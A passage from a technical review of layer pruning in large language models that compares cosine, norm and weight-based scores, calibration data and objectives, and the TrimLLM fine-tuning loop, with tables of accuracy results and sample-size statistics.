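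The squared ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm would be a better stand-in for rank. It gives 1, 4 and 1 for the three matrices, doesn't depend on scale, and never exceeds the true rank. It requires singular values, but computing them may be practical. For a 512-token text in LLaMA-7B, this takes a small multiple of 4,096 × 512², or about 1.1 billion, operations per sublayer. The total for all 64 sublayers is a small multiple of 70 billion, compared with about 7 trillion for running the model on the same text. The difference in time would be smaller, because GPUs are less efficient at computing singular values than at running the model.

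Even an exact measure of rank would not show that a medical model can spare its high-rank activations, because a difficult medical question might well need many directions. There is also little practical evidence that it can spare them. Using the norm score alone, Hu and colleagues could remove only about 15 percent of LLaMA-7B before performance suffered.

### How much of the score is depth

An activation score may reflect little more than a layer's depth. In most current models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes as well known. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If each layer adds a vector of norm 1 in an independent random direction, the squared norms add up on average, so the stream's norm after L layers is about √L. The norm grows faster if the added vectors tend to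 point in the same direction as the stream, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be roughly linear early in training.

In the simple case, the cosine similarity between the input and output of layer L + 1 is about √(L/(L + 1)). The fifth layer has a cosine score of 0.11 and the 32nd a score of 0.016, even though both add a vector of the same length and contribute equally to the final sum. Men and colleagues derive the same pattern for untrained models. Training could cancel this pattern by making later layers add longer vectors, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages this.

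Csordás and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The length of the residual stream grew rapidly with depth, while the vectors that the sublayers added grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the length of these vectors stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Layers in the second half will therefore tend to have low cosine scores.

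Depth affects TrimLLM's norm score even more directly. Hu and colleagues count the residual connection as part of each layer, so xᵢ is most naturally the residual stream after sublayer i. If its norm grows with depth, dropping the sublayers with the largest norms first means starting from the last sublayer and working backward. Men and colleagues found that ranking layers by residual-stream norm gave the same order as ranking them by depth. Removing layers in that order preserved MMLU accuracy well but gave relatively poor perplexity.

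If the norm keeps growing through the last layer, the score would remove the last MLP first, which is a particularly bad choice. Men and colleagues found that removing the last MLP from LLaMA 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 12.35, while removing the attention sublayer beside it raised perplexity only to 7.65. If xᵢ instead means only what the sublayer adds, the score would remove the sublayers with the largest contributions first, which is nearly the opposite of the cosine score's order.

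Depth is a reasonable guide to which layers can be removed. When Men and colleagues removed single layers, the ones that mattered least were mostly in the middle and later parts of the model. Gromov and colleagues tested how much the angle adds to depth by comparing their angle-based method with simply removing the deepest layers except the last. Without fine-tuning, the simple rule did much worse, so the angle contains useful information beyond depth. After a little fine-tuning, the two performed about equally well.

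The same comparison would help evaluate TrimLLM's tie-breaker. If breaking ties by layer number worked as well as breaking them by activation norm, the norm would add nothing and the argument about rank would be unnecessary. A more basic problem is that a score that mostly reflects depth is little help in finding medical or legal layers, because a layer's depth is the same in every field.

### A small change that decides the answer

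The cosine score is based on the assumption that a layer which barely changes the stream barely changes the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail completely. For any calibration set without repeated inputs and any positive ε, however small, there is a transformer that answers every question in the set correctly and has a middle layer with a cosine score of ε, the lowest of all its layers. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

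Their construction relies on two things. Later layers amplify a small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect, and other layers make large changes to parts of the vector that don't affect the answer. A toy model with three layers and three numbers in its residual stream shows the idea. It answers "yes" if the second number ends up above 1 and "no" if it ends up below −1. For a question whose correct answer is "yes", the stream starts as (10, −0.05, 0):

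| Layer | What it does | Stream afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 0.1 to the second number | (10, 0.05, 0) | 0.00005 |
| B | Adds 10 to the third number | (10, 0.05, 10) | 0.29 |
| C | Adds 100 times the second number to itself | (10, 5.05, 10) | 0.06 |

The second number ends at 5.05, so the model correctly answers "yes". Without layer A, layer C amplifies −0.05 instead of 0.05, the second number ends at −5.05, and the model answers "no". If the signs of the second number and layer A's addition are both reversed whenever the correct answer is "no", removing layer A makes the model wrong on every question. Removing layer B, which has by far the highest score, changes no answers.

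The theorem shows only that such transformers exist, and training might rarely produce them. But layer 16 of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaves somewhat like layer A. It has a very low cosine score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect.

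One could check by running OLMo with and without layer 16 and measuring whether the difference between the two streams grows at each later layer. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later layers, but the second-half layers were still about as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token. A layer with a low score can therefore matter even if later layers don't amplify its small contribution, because that contribution goes almost directly into the prediction.

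### How well the cosine score predicts damage

Hinostroza and colleagues tested how well the cosine score predicts the effect of removing a layer. They removed layers individually from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested each shortened model on ten datasets. If the score predicted the change in accuracy perfectly, the correlation between them would be −1, because removing a higher-scoring layer should reduce accuracy more. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these values shows that the score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in the change in accuracy.

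The correlations exclude the first two and last two layers, which are easy to identify as important. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, but a developer mostly has to choose among the middle layers. Many middle layers each lower accuracy by a similarly small amount when removed, so their ranking by accuracy is partly noise that no score could predict.

This also affects their finding that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4 percent of the time, so by this measure the score is barely better than chance. But the measure counts harmless errors, such as ranking a layer ninth instead of tenth. Their criterion for substantial errors is fairer, and by it the score still did poorly, failing in 53.6 percent of cases.

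The score does better at choosing layers to remove than these correlations suggest. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B separately for each of eight tasks, without fine-tuning, and rescored the remaining parts after each removal. The times below are averages over four other calibration sets:

| Score used to choose layers | Time to remove a quarter of the model | Mean accuracy on eight tasks (%) |
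|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 70.0 |
| Cosine score | 9 minutes | 59.5 |
| Perplexity after removal | 4.6 hours | 54.9 |
| Accuracy after removal | 4.6 hours | 67.5 |

Choosing layers by accuracy was clearly best, but the cosine score beat perplexity after removal, which takes about 30 times as long to compute. So a removal score isn't always better than an activation score. For a cut of this size, fine-tuning afterwards also closes most of the gap between accuracy and cosine.

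The accuracy lost by removing low-scoring layers also depends on the task and the model. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) used the score to choose four layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy fell only from 68.4 to 66.8 percent on MMLU, but from 70.4 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, removing the three lowest-scoring layers reduced MMLU accuracy from 74.3 to 56.1 percent.

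Sakajo and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), an activation score that compares how similar the tokens are to one another before and after a layer. In Qwen, CKA selected three layers that the cosine score did not, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 70.0 percent. In Llama, the two selections differed in only one of four layers, with CKA selecting layer 31 instead of layer 27. That change reduced accuracy on GSM8K math problems to 5.8 percent, although MMLU accuracy was still 66.9 percent.

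### Attention sublayers and GatePrune

Scores that take little compute work considerably better for choosing which attention sublayers to remove than for choosing whole layers. Saikumar and Varghese used the cosine score to remove 16 of the 40 attention sublayers from LLaMA-13B, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Removing four whole layers by the same score lowered it to 63.9 percent. The 16 sublayers contain more weights than the four layers, since an attention sublayer has about a third of a layer's weights.

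Saikumar and Varghese suggest that deep attention sublayers learn during training to suppress their own output because earlier layers have already moved most of the needed information between tokens. In the models they measured, attention's output shrinks to a small fraction of the residual stream in the later layers. They also tested whether the MLP that follows amplifies the change caused by removing attention, as layer C does in the toy model. For the tested sublayers that their method would remove, the layer's output with and without attention had a cosine similarity of at least 0.983, so the MLP did not immediately amplify the change.

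Their own method, GatePrune, doesn't run the model at all. An attention sublayer uses two weight matrices, the query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k, to decide how much each token should draw on the others. GatePrune scores the sublayer by the Frobenius norm of their product:

m = ‖W_q W_kᵀ‖

If m is close to zero, each token draws almost equally on every token it can see, so the sublayer adds little more than an average. GatePrune removes the sublayers with the smallest m. Scoring a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 0.3 seconds on a GPU, or 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. A small m doesn't guarantee a small output, since the average itself can be large, but Saikumar and Varghese found that in deep layers the output is usually small.

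GatePrune's ranking of the 40 attention sublayers in LLaMA-13B had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the rise in perplexity after removing each one. Its correlation with the cosine score was 0.91. Given these two values, the correlation between the cosine score and the rise in perplexity must be above 0.5, which is stronger than any correlation Hinostroza and colleagues found.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Saikumar and Varghese ranked only attention sublayers, used perplexity instead of accuracy, included the first and last layers, and reported the correlation for only one model. If early attention sublayers matter a lot and late ones matter little, any score that falls steadily with depth will have a high correlation.

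Saikumar and Varghese therefore compared GatePrune with removing the deepest attention sublayers, and GatePrune gave lower perplexity for every number of sublayers they tried. But the two methods removed nearly the same sublayers. In the second version of LLaMA-13B, GatePrune removed sublayers 23 to 36, 38 and 39, so 14 of its 16 choices were among the deepest 16. Most of its benefit over the depth rule at this size must come from keeping sublayers 37 and 40. When they removed 22 or more sublayers, the cosine score chose exactly the deepest ones.

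### When to use each score

GatePrune is useful when a developer wants a faster general model and lacks the data or hardware to run calibration. It can't identify which layers of a pretrained model matter for medicine or law, since it ranks them the same way for every domain. The ranking changes only if fine-tuning changes the query or key weights.

The cosine score is a reasonable way to choose which attention sublayers to remove, or to choose up to about a quarter of the layers to remove before fine-tuning. The developer should still test the shortened model on the target task, including questions that require a written answer, because multiple-choice accuracy can hide serious damage.

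For larger cuts, the cosine score can serve as a filter. In a 32-layer model, a developer could run the removal test on only the 12 layers with the lowest cosine scores, which takes 12 tests per round instead of 32. The removal test would catch a layer like OLMo's layer 16. The filter would miss layers like layer B in the toy model, which change the stream a lot without affecting the answer. Developers can accept this unless they need the smallest possible model, but it makes the filter unsuitable for a study of which layers a domain depends on.

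Activation norm has the weakest support. It is acceptable for breaking ties between candidates that do equally little measured damage, but layer number might work just as well and requires no computation.

None of these scores is strong evidence about layer specialization. The cosine score and the activation norm depend on the calibration text, so medical and legal texts can produce different rankings. But both rankings will follow the same trend with depth, and they may agree closely even if the two fields rely on different layers. Hinostroza and colleagues found that accuracy after removal varies much more between datasets than the cosine score does. A study that finds the same cosine ranking in every domain may therefore have measured mostly the growth of the residual stream.

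## Choosing the calibration data and the objective

Every score described so far, except GatePrune, needs an objective, such as perplexity or accuracy, and some data to compute it on. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this pair the calibration configuration in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*. If certain layers were redundant for every use of the model, any sensible configuration would identify roughly the same ones. Otherwise, a ranking made on web pages could lead a developer to remove layers the model needs to answer medical questions.

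### Perplexity on web text and margins on questions

Kim and colleagues removed seven or nine layers from three models with about 8 billion parameters each (LLaMA 3, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3), using two combinations of objective and calibration data. The first was perplexity on C4, a large collection of web pages. The second was a task-likelihood margin, which compares the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of wrong ones, computed on Commonsense 170k, a set of training questions from several commonsense benchmarks. Each calibration set had 64 examples, and they did not fine-tune the shortened models.

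Within each configuration, they tried seven algorithms for choosing the layers: removal in one step, greedy removal as in TALE, beam search, a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimization, constrained binary optimization, and a fast method that refines a set step by step. Beam search works like greedy removal but keeps the five best partial sets at each step instead of one.

Under perplexity, the removed layers mostly formed a continuous stretch in the middle and later part of the model. Under the margin, they were more scattered. The results for LLaMA 3.1 with seven layers removed in one step show how different the two shortened models were:

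| Test | Full model | Layers chosen by perplexity on C4 | Layers chosen by margin on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity on three text collections | 10.3 | 21.0 | 166.3 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 79.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 74.6 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions (%) | 82.5 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 54.9 | 36.4 | 43.0 |
| PIQA, everyday physics (%) | 81.1 | 75.0 | 69.0 |
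| BoolQ (%) | 83.0 | 62.6 | 73.7 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

The mean accuracies are only 3.2 points apart, but the differences on individual benchmarks are larger and go in both directions. The margin's selection scored about 11 points higher on WinoGrande and BoolQ, and five to six points lower on ARC-Easy and PIQA.

The most extreme case was Qwen3 with nine layers removed in one step. Choosing the layers by perplexity gave a mean perplexity of 32.4, while choosing them by the margin gave 54,071. This damage hardly showed in mean multiple-choice accuracy, which was 54.7 percent with perplexity and 53.3 percent with the margin.

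Kim and colleagues conclude that the configuration affects perplexity and the choice of layers to remove much more than the search algorithm does, but that the same isn't true for accuracy. Mean accuracy changed by at most 5.8 points with the configuration and by up to 7.5 with the algorithm. The margin gave the higher mean accuracy in only 25 of the 42 combinations of model, cut and algorithm, even though its calibration questions resembled the test questions.

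Kim and colleagues' evidence about which layers are removed is weaker than it could be. They measured agreement between algorithms using Jaccard overlap, the number of layers that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Under perplexity, the mean overlap was 0.63 in the LLaMA models but only 0.36 in Qwen3. Under the margin, it was 0.51 across all three models. Two random sets of seven layers out of 32 would have an overlap of about 0.13, so the algorithms do agree to some extent. But they don't report the overlap between the two configurations, which would have tested their main claim directly. They support that claim with a chart of the removed layers instead.

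The evidence for simple search is also mixed. For LLaMA 3 under the margin, removing seven layers in one step took nine minutes and left an accuracy of 58.0 percent. Greedy removal took 54 minutes and reached 60.7 percent, and beam search took almost four hours and reached 60.1 percent. In Qwen3, however, greedy removal beat one-step removal by 5.6 points after removing seven layers and by 6.8 points after removing nine. These gains are as large as any effect of the configuration on accuracy, and they are consistent with Hinostroza and colleagues' finding that rescoring after each removal often helps.

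### Separating the objective from the data

Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the data together, as they acknowledge, so their experiment can't show which was responsible. The margin isn't defined on C4, because web pages don't come with wrong answers to compare, but perplexity on the commonsense questions would have been easy to compute. The likely cause would have been the objective if this had selected the same stretch of layers as perplexity on C4, or the data if it had selected scattered layers.

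They also used a single random seed. Sixty-four web texts of up to 2,048 tokens can provide over 100,000 predictions to average, while 64 questions provide only 64 margins. The margin's ranking may therefore be noisier, and noise alone would scatter the selected layers. A second draw of 64 questions would have shown how much of the scatter came from noise.

Two other studies each hold either the calibration data or the objective fixed. In *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) scored layers in several ways on the same 2,000 C4 samples, then removed a quarter of each model. The table gives mean accuracy on seven benchmarks before any repair. The Taylor score uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would rise without the layer.

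| Score, computed on C4 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (%) | Qwen1.5 7B (%) | Qwen2 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.0 | 65.5 | 59.9 |
| Perplexity after removal | 61.2 | 35.9 | 45.7 |
| Cosine score | 57.2 | 52.1 | 45.8 |
| Taylor score | 43.3 | 51.2 | 45.9 |

With the data fixed, changing the score moved accuracy by 18 points in Llama and 16 in Qwen1.5, but hardly at all in the smallest model. Perplexity was the best of the three scores for Llama and by far the worst for Qwen1.5. A developer therefore can't assume a score that worked on one model will work on another, even with the same calibration data.

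Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SliMOO*, provide the opposite comparison, with a fixed objective and different data. Their objective is the KL divergence, which measures how far the shortened model's predictions are from those of the full model. If p₀(w) is the probability that the full model gives to the next token w, and p(w) is the probability that the shortened model gives to it, the divergence at one position is

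KL = Σ p₀(w) · log(p₀(w) / p(w))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Li and colleagues average it over the calibration tokens and divide by the full model's average uncertainty, so that they can compare subjects in which the next token is easy to predict with subjects in which it is hard. The calculation needs no labeled answers.

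They searched for the best 20 of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers to remove, using calibration data from one domain at a time:

| Calibration data | Perplexity on general text | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Knowledge and common sense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 5.7 | 52.5 | 58.3 | 72.3 |
| Educational web pages | 9.88 | 24.3 | 35.0 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics | 10.75 | 36.1 | 34.9 | 66.4 |
| Code | 9.89 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
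| Commonsense questions | 11.35 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 67.5 |

Each kind of data produced the best result in its own column. The comparison varied only the data, except that Li and colleagues counted just the solution tokens for mathematics and code. So the choice of data matters independently of the objective. It matters most for mathematics and code, where the best and worst choices differ by more than 11 points. On knowledge and common sense the range is under three points, which suggests that a developer who only needs multiple-choice answers could use generic text with little loss.

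### Calibrating on several domains at once

Optimizing for one domain tends to lower performance on the others, as the last table shows. Mixing the data may not fix this, because an average can be good even if one domain does badly. When Li and colleagues pooled all four sources and minimized a single average, the model scored only 27.9 percent on mathematics and 35.6 percent on code.

SliMOO instead keeps a separate score for each domain. It first removes each layer on its own and records the divergence in all four domains, which gives a rough estimate of which layers are risky to remove. Over 30 generations, it then evolves a small population of candidate sets of layers to remove, mostly by swapping a removed layer for a kept one, and uses the estimate to make risky removals less likely. After each generation it keeps sets for which no other set is at least as good in every domain and better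 in at least one. For the 70-billion-parameter model this takes over ten hours on two GPUs. The resulting model scored 34.4 percent on mathematics, 39.1 on code and 66.9 on knowledge and common sense, close to or above the best single-domain result in each.

This advantage could come from the mixed data or from the search. Li and colleagues tested this by rerunning earlier methods on SliMOO's data, with the same number of tokens:

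| Removed from Llama 3.1 70B | Method | Mathematics: web pages → mixed data (%) | Code: web pages → mixed data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of layers | Cosine score (ShortGPT) | 12.9 → 13.2 | 15.5 → 19.5 |
| 25% of layers | EvoPress, evolutionary search | 24.3 → 27.9 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| 25% of layers | SliMOO | mixed only: 34.4 | mixed only: 39.1 |
| 33% of sublayers | EvoPress | 10.3 → 28.3 | 15.1 → 24.0 |
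| 33% of sublayers | FinerCut, output change | 13.1 → 18.2 | 7.9 → 16.3 |
| 33% of sublayers | SliMOO | mixed only: 27.3 | mixed only: 30.8 |

Better data closed only about a third of the gap between EvoPress and SliMOO on mathematics when whole layers were removed, but it put EvoPress a point ahead when sublayers were removed. The cosine score's result on mathematics barely changed with the data, as expected, since the score mostly follows depth.

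Li and colleagues also tested the methods on MedMCQA, the medical exam questions from the opening example, where the full model scored 69.3 percent. With a quarter of the layers removed, mixed data raised accuracy from 54.7 to 58.0 percent for EvoPress and from 56.3 to 60.0 for the cosine score, while SliMOO reached 62.7. None of the methods had been calibrated on medical questions, so variety in the calibration data seems to help in a field that the data leave out. For the same reason, we can't tell from these results how much better a ranking made for medicine would do.

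Fine-tuning narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. After LoRA training on general instructions, the SliMOO model scored 48.0 percent on mathematics, and the EvoPress model, whose layers had been chosen using web pages, scored 42.2 percent. The gap shrank from ten points before training to about six after it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, found a much smaller benefit from mixing. They removed channels, which are single dimensions inside a layer's weight matrices, rather than whole layers. Their mixed set combined Wikipedia, web pages, code and mathematics. With a quarter of Qwen2.5 14B removed, mean accuracy was 53.94 percent with mixed data and 53.96 percent with single-domain data. With half removed, it was 37.4 percent with mixed data and 35.9 percent with single-domain data. Wu and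 colleagues describe the mixed set as consistently better, which the 25 percent result doesn't support. However, all six of their tests measured common sense or simple science. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the gains would have appeared in mathematics and code, which Wu and colleagues left out of the comparison.

### Data for repairing a model

Some studies appear to show that the calibration data hardly matter, but they vary the data used to repair a shortened model, after the layers have already been chosen. Bahri and colleagues put a small linear map in place of each removed layer. If h is the vector that would have entered the layer, the map adds

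g(h) = hA + b

to it, with A and b fitted so that g(h) is as close as possible to what the layer used to add. They fitted the maps for Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, on three different sources:

| How the removed layers were chosen | No repair (%) | Repair fitted on C4 (%) | On Wikipedia text (%) | On instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine score | 55.1 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 54.7 |
| Deepest layers except the last | 53.5 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 52.2 |
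| Smallest weights | 34.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 35.2 |

Changing the source of the repair data moved accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But the removed layers are the same across each row, because two of the three selection rules use no data and the cosine score always used C4. Accuracy differs by as much as 21 points between rows, so the choice of layers mattered far more here than the repair data.

Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, fitted a similar map to replace a block of seven layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The repair raised mean accuracy from 42.6 percent to about 60, whether they fitted it on 16 sequences of web text (59.3 percent) or 128 (60.0). They had already chosen the seven layers using 128 sequences from C4. A different sample might have led them to choose a different block, but this comparison doesn't test that.

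A repair needs little data partly because every token provides a complete target vector, which has 4,096 numbers in this model. With 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, that gives 65,536 targets. A ranking based on accuracy uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Also, a small change in the map changes the model only slightly, whereas a small change in a score can change which layer the developer removes.

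### How many examples a ranking needs

If a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly, its accuracy on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 questions and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. The same model could easily score 46 or 54 percent on a second sample of 200 questions.

A removal test is somewhat more precise than this, because the full and the shortened model answer the same questions. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, and only the answers that change affect the difference. Suppose removing a layer changes 20 of 200 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then √20/200, or 2.2 percentage points.

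That is still enough to make the ranking unreliable. Suppose that removing layer 12 truly lowers the score by two points and removing layer 20 lowers it by four. If each estimate has an independent error of 2.2 points, the test will put the two layers in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 1,500 questions and the same share of changed answers, the chance of that falls to about 4 percent.

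Choosing the best result makes matters worse. Imagine a model with 32 layers in which no single removal affects true accuracy. Each removal will still appear to help or hurt by a few points, and the developer will pick the one that appears to help most. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so with 200 questions the best removal will seem to raise accuracy by 2.07 × 2.2, or about 4.6 points. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, assuming that each removal changes a tenth of the answers:

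| Questions | Standard error of one accuracy (points) | Standard error of the change (points) | Apparent gain from the best of 32 harmless removals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,500 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The errors are probably correlated, since removing neighbouring layers may change some of the same answers, and this reduces the apparent gain due to chance. But a stepwise search selects the best-scoring option at every step, and each selection can add to that gain. An improvement of three points on the questions used to select the layers is therefore weak evidence that a layer was harmful. An improvement of 20 points, such as TALE's on hard school mathematics, is far too large to attribute to chance.

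Naim and colleagues found that TALE's results were stable with more than about 500 examples, which is roughly what the table suggests. Objectives that average over many tokens may need fewer texts. When Li and colleagues halved SliMOO's calibration data from 65,536 to 32,768 tokens per domain, the search chose the same layers. At 8,192 tokens per domain, the mathematics score fell from 34.4 to 29.0 percent.

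Another of their results suggests that the choice may be less stable than this. When they gave half of the calibration data to code, mathematics still had about 43,700 tokens, more than had been enough before, but its score fell to 18.3 percent. Li and colleagues present this as a way to steer the search toward a preferred domain. It's not obvious why this would work, since SliMOO scores each domain separately, and part of the drop may come from the different sample. They got nearly the same scores when they repeated the search with different random seeds, but that tests the search and not the sample of data.

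The direct test is to draw several calibration sets from the same source and see whether they select the same layers. In the study behind Adaptive-LoRA, a fine-tuning method that also ranks layers, the overlap between the layers selected in repeated draws was 0.52 with 10 inputs, 0.65 with 30 and 0.69 with 100, where 1 would mean identical selections. Most of the improvement came by 30 inputs, and the selections still differed considerably at 100.

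A difference between domains has to exceed the variation between samples from the same domain to count as specialization. If two medical samples of 30 inputs overlap by 0.65, an overlap of 0.60 between a medical and a legal sample is hardly evidence that the two fields use different layers.

### A procedure for choosing a configuration

A developer who wants to trim a model for one field can guard against most of these problems as follows:

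1. Divide the labeled questions into a training set, a calibration set of at least 500 and a held-out set of similar size or larger. Keep the calibration questions out of the training data, because a fine-tuned model may have memorized its training questions and would then seem to lose less from a removal than it really does.
2. Choose an objective that matches how people will use the model. If it has to write answers, include written answers in the calibration. If the full model is still guessing, use the loss on the correct answers until training has lifted accuracy above chance.
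3. Rank the layers on two separate halves of the calibration set and compute the overlap between the layers that each half would remove. If it's low, add more questions before removing anything.
4. Rank them again on general text. A layer that looks dispensable for medicine but not for general text is a risk if the model also has to write fluent explanations.
5. Choose the layers, and decide when to stop, using the calibration set alone. If the removal happens in several rounds, draw fresh calibration questions for each round where there are enough of them.
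6. Test the final model once on the held-out set, together with the full model and a model of the same size whose layers were chosen on general text. All three should receive the same fine-tuning. If the general-text model does equally well, the domain data made no measurable difference to the choice of layers.

If the two shortened models answer 100 of 1,000 held-out questions differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is one percentage point. A three-point lead would then be good evidence for the domain-specific choice, but a one-point lead could easily be chance.

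## Dropping layers during domain fine-tuning

The methods described so far choose layers on a finished model, whether or not training follows. TrimLLM alternates between training and removing layers, dropping one sublayer after each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Hu and colleagues argue that removing many parameters at once moves the model's outputs too far from the full model's, but that training can bring them back after each removal if the removals are small.

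### The TrimLLM loop

In LLaMA-7B, the loop starts with 64 sublayers and works as follows:

1. Before any training, run a calibration scan of every sublayer.
2. Freeze all but the highest-scoring quarter. In LLaMA-7B, this leaves 16 sublayers that training can change.
3. Train for one epoch.
4. Draw a new calibration sample from the task's validation data and score every remaining sublayer again.
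5. Drop the sublayer with the lowest score. If several tie, drop the one with the largest activation norm.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the model is small or fast enough, or until its accuracy reaches a limit that the developer has set.

If the loop drops a trainable sublayer, it doesn't unfreeze another to replace it. A half-size LLaMA-7B has 32 sublayers left, so at least 16 of them still have their original weights from before fine-tuning.

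The loop scores a sublayer before the training that follows its removal, so the score doesn't account for how much of the damage the next epoch would repair. Su and colleagues found that methods that chose layers without applying their linear repair missed the best repaired model by up to 189 percent. A greedy search that applied the repair before each score lowered perplexity by 20 to 66 percent compared with ReplaceMe, an earlier repair method. Fine-tuning before each score would require a separate training run for every candidate, or 64 runs to remove the first sublayer.

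### Accuracy at half size and below

Hu and colleagues tested TrimLLM on five sets of multiple-choice questions. PIQA and SciQ cover everyday physics and school science, and MedMCQA covers medicine. For law, they trained on court cases from a collection called LexGLUE and tested on the law questions in MMLU. For finance, they trained on a mixture of financial questions, general instructions and ChatGPT dialogues, and tested on MMLU's economics questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA-7B:

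| Model | PIQA | SciQ | MedMCQA | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Before fine-tuning | 77.4 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.4 | 95.6 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| TrimLLM, 50% of original size | 81.8 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| TrimLLM, 40% | 77.6 | 91.2 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| TrimLLM, 30% | 68.5 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
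| Random half removed | 65.4 | 78.5 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Top half removed | 68.7 | 82.2 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 26.0 |
| Bottom half removed | 50.6 | 63.9 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 16.8 |

At half size, the model scores within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning on every test. The published abstract reports no loss in accuracy at compression ratios of 50 to 60 percent, which is roughly true only at 50 percent. With 40 percent of the model left, accuracy on MedMCQA is 7.1 points lower, and the entire gain from fine-tuning on PIQA is lost. With 30 percent left, the model does worse on both PIQA and SciQ than it did before fine-tuning.

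The results for LLaMA-13B are similar. At half size it scores 56.9 percent on MedMCQA, compared with 57.2 percent with full fine-tuning, and its largest drop is 2.6 points, on finance.

Hu and colleagues also tested two sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, and concluded that the method generalizes, but the losses are larger for OPT. At half size, OPT-6.7B falls from 95.3 to 88.5 percent on SciQ, slightly below the 89.0 it scored before fine-tuning. It falls from 41.0 to 37.5 on law and from 49.8 to 44.3 on MedMCQA. That means it keeps about 78 percent of its above-chance accuracy in medicine, whereas LLaMA-7B keeps 95 percent. OPT-1.3B drops from 46.2 to 43.9 on MedMCQA and from 91.7 to 88.4 on SciQ. Its law result is uninformative because it scores only 24.7 even with all its layers and full fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing.

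When the model is cut to half its size, TrimLLM beats the three simple rules by at least 18 points on MedMCQA. But the gap may not come only from the choice of layers. TrimLLM removes one sublayer at a time and takes 32 epochs to halve the model. Sajjad and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues credit for the rules, removed the layers all at once and then trained for three epochs. If the baselines followed that schedule, TrimLLM also removed layers more gradually and trained for about ten times as many epochs. Sajjad and colleagues saw no benefit from training for more than three epochs, though their models had only 12 layers. A fairer baseline would drop random sublayers one at a time and receive the same training.

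All five tests are multiple-choice, so the shortened models probably look more capable than they are. A half-size medical model that picks the right option 53 percent of the time may still be poor at writing a discharge letter. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance on code generation as well as mathematics, and that the layers responsible differed between model families and tasks.

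### Freezing three quarters of the model

Hu and colleagues train only a quarter of the sublayers, a technique they call sparse updating, because updating every weight can make a model lose existing knowledge and because there is little point in training sublayers that the loop will later discard. Sparse updating alone has little effect on accuracy. With all 64 sublayers in place but only 16 trainable, LLaMA-7B scores 53.7 percent on MedMCQA, compared with 54.6 percent with full fine-tuning, and it does slightly better than with full fine-tuning on PIQA, law and finance.

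Freezing has a large effect on how far the model can shrink. Hu and colleagues looked for the smallest model that kept more than 90 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They varied both the number of trainable sublayers and the rule for choosing what to drop:

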